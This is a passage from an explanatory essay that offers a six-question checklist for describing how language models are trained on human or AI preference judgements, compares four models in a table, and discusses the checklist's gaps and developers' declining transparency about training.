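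Their discussion of preference models shows why the form of a judgement matters. They report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different groups among raters, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers to do so. Suppose people rank a funny, a plain and a sad poem. If half rank them in that order and half in reverse, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if all six possible orders are equally common, but then a third of people like the plain poem best, whereas in the first case nobody does. If each person labels only one pair, no number of labels will distinguish the two cases.

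### Six questions

Adding the judge to the two schemes gives a short checklist. Who or what judges the answers? What form does a judgement take? Do the developers train a separate reward model? How do they update the policy? Whose answers do they use? What limits the policy's drift from its starting point?

Describing a training method often requires identifying two sets of answers, those that people or models judged and those used to train the policy, because they may not be the same. The two sets differ for InstructGPT but match for DPO on a fixed dataset.

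The table applies the checklist to four models and adds the three senses of RLHF. The DPO example is the Tülu 2 model that Ivison and colleagues trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. The AI-feedback example is the summariser that Lee and colleagues trained on labels from PaLM 2.

| | InstructGPT | text-davinci-002 | Tülu 2 with DPO | Summariser with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | About 40 contractors | Human raters | Anthropic's human raters | PaLM 2 Large |
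| Form of judgement | Ranking of four to nine answers | Score out of 7 | Better of two | Probability that each of two answers is better |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Policy update | PPO | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO's loss | A version of REINFORCE |
| Answers judged | Mostly from supervised models | From a mix of earlier models | From Anthropic's models | From an existing dataset |
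| Answers the policy learns from | Its own | Those scored 7, and answers people wrote | The judged pairs | Its own |
| Limit on drift | KL penalty, plus pretraining text | Not disclosed | β, inside the loss | KL penalty |
| RLHF as the three-stage procedure | Yes | No | No | No, because the judge is a model |
| RLHF as the objective | Yes, with an extra term | No | Yes, when DPO's assumptions hold | Yes |
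| RLHF in the broad sense | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No, unless any overseer counts |

Each of these models has a different pattern in the last three rows. If someone says only that a model "was not trained with RLHF", it could be any of the last three models, which have little in common.

A writer who mentions a model rarely needs to fill in a whole table. "Supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote or scored 7 out of 7" covers most of the questions for text-davinci-002. Scale gave a description nearly that short when it compared the model with its successor. If there is room for only a few words, it is probably best to name the judge and the update, as in "DPO on human comparisons".

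### What the checklist misses

The checklist doesn't cover what the judges were told, so two projects could give the same six answers and still teach their models different things. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Using the evaluation instructions for training too would not have changed any InstructGPT entry in the table.

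In 2023, Casper and colleagues drew up a longer list of details that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors. It includes how a company chose and trained its evaluators, how it picked the examples they judged, how it controlled quality, and how the reward model's loss treats disagreement between raters. A company that took examples from a public app should also disclose how it guarded against deliberate data poisoning. The list is meant to reveal risks, and none of its eleven items concerns the algorithm that updates the policy. An auditor could therefore check every item without learning whether the developers had used PPO or DPO, so the two lists work better together than either does alone.

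The checklist also describes only one stage of training, while recent models go through several. DeepSeek-R1 would need a column for each of its two reinforcement learning stages, and the second column would need to list two judges: a program for maths and a reward model for helpfulness. Even then, the checklist would omit the training settings, so anyone trying to reproduce a result would still need the code.

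### Why developers may not answer

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored AI companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies that had been in it from the start also became less open. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta had described five rounds of training in detail in its Llama 2 report, but it released no technical report for Llama 4.

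Releasing a model's parameters does not solve this, since they contain no record of who judged the answers. On the website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five developers that release their models' parameters outscored the eight that do not, yet Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. A developer with a low score may still disclose enough to fill in some of the checklist, because the index covers many other subjects, such as monitoring after release. DeepSeek, for example, has described its training methods in more detail than its rank suggests.

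Companies have reasons for secrecy. Casper and colleagues accept that publishing details critical to a model's capabilities could help people misuse the technology. That is a weak reason to withhold answers as general as these six, and OpenAI published all of them for InstructGPT. Competition is probably a stronger motive, especially for keeping preference data secret. Questions about judges can also be embarrassing. Casper and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work.

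*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) argues for open or partly open releases of reward models, so that outsiders can test what the models reward. If details are too sensitive to publish, Casper and colleagues suggest disclosing them privately to auditors. An auditor could then check a company's account of its training, but a researcher trying to reproduce the method would still have to guess those details.
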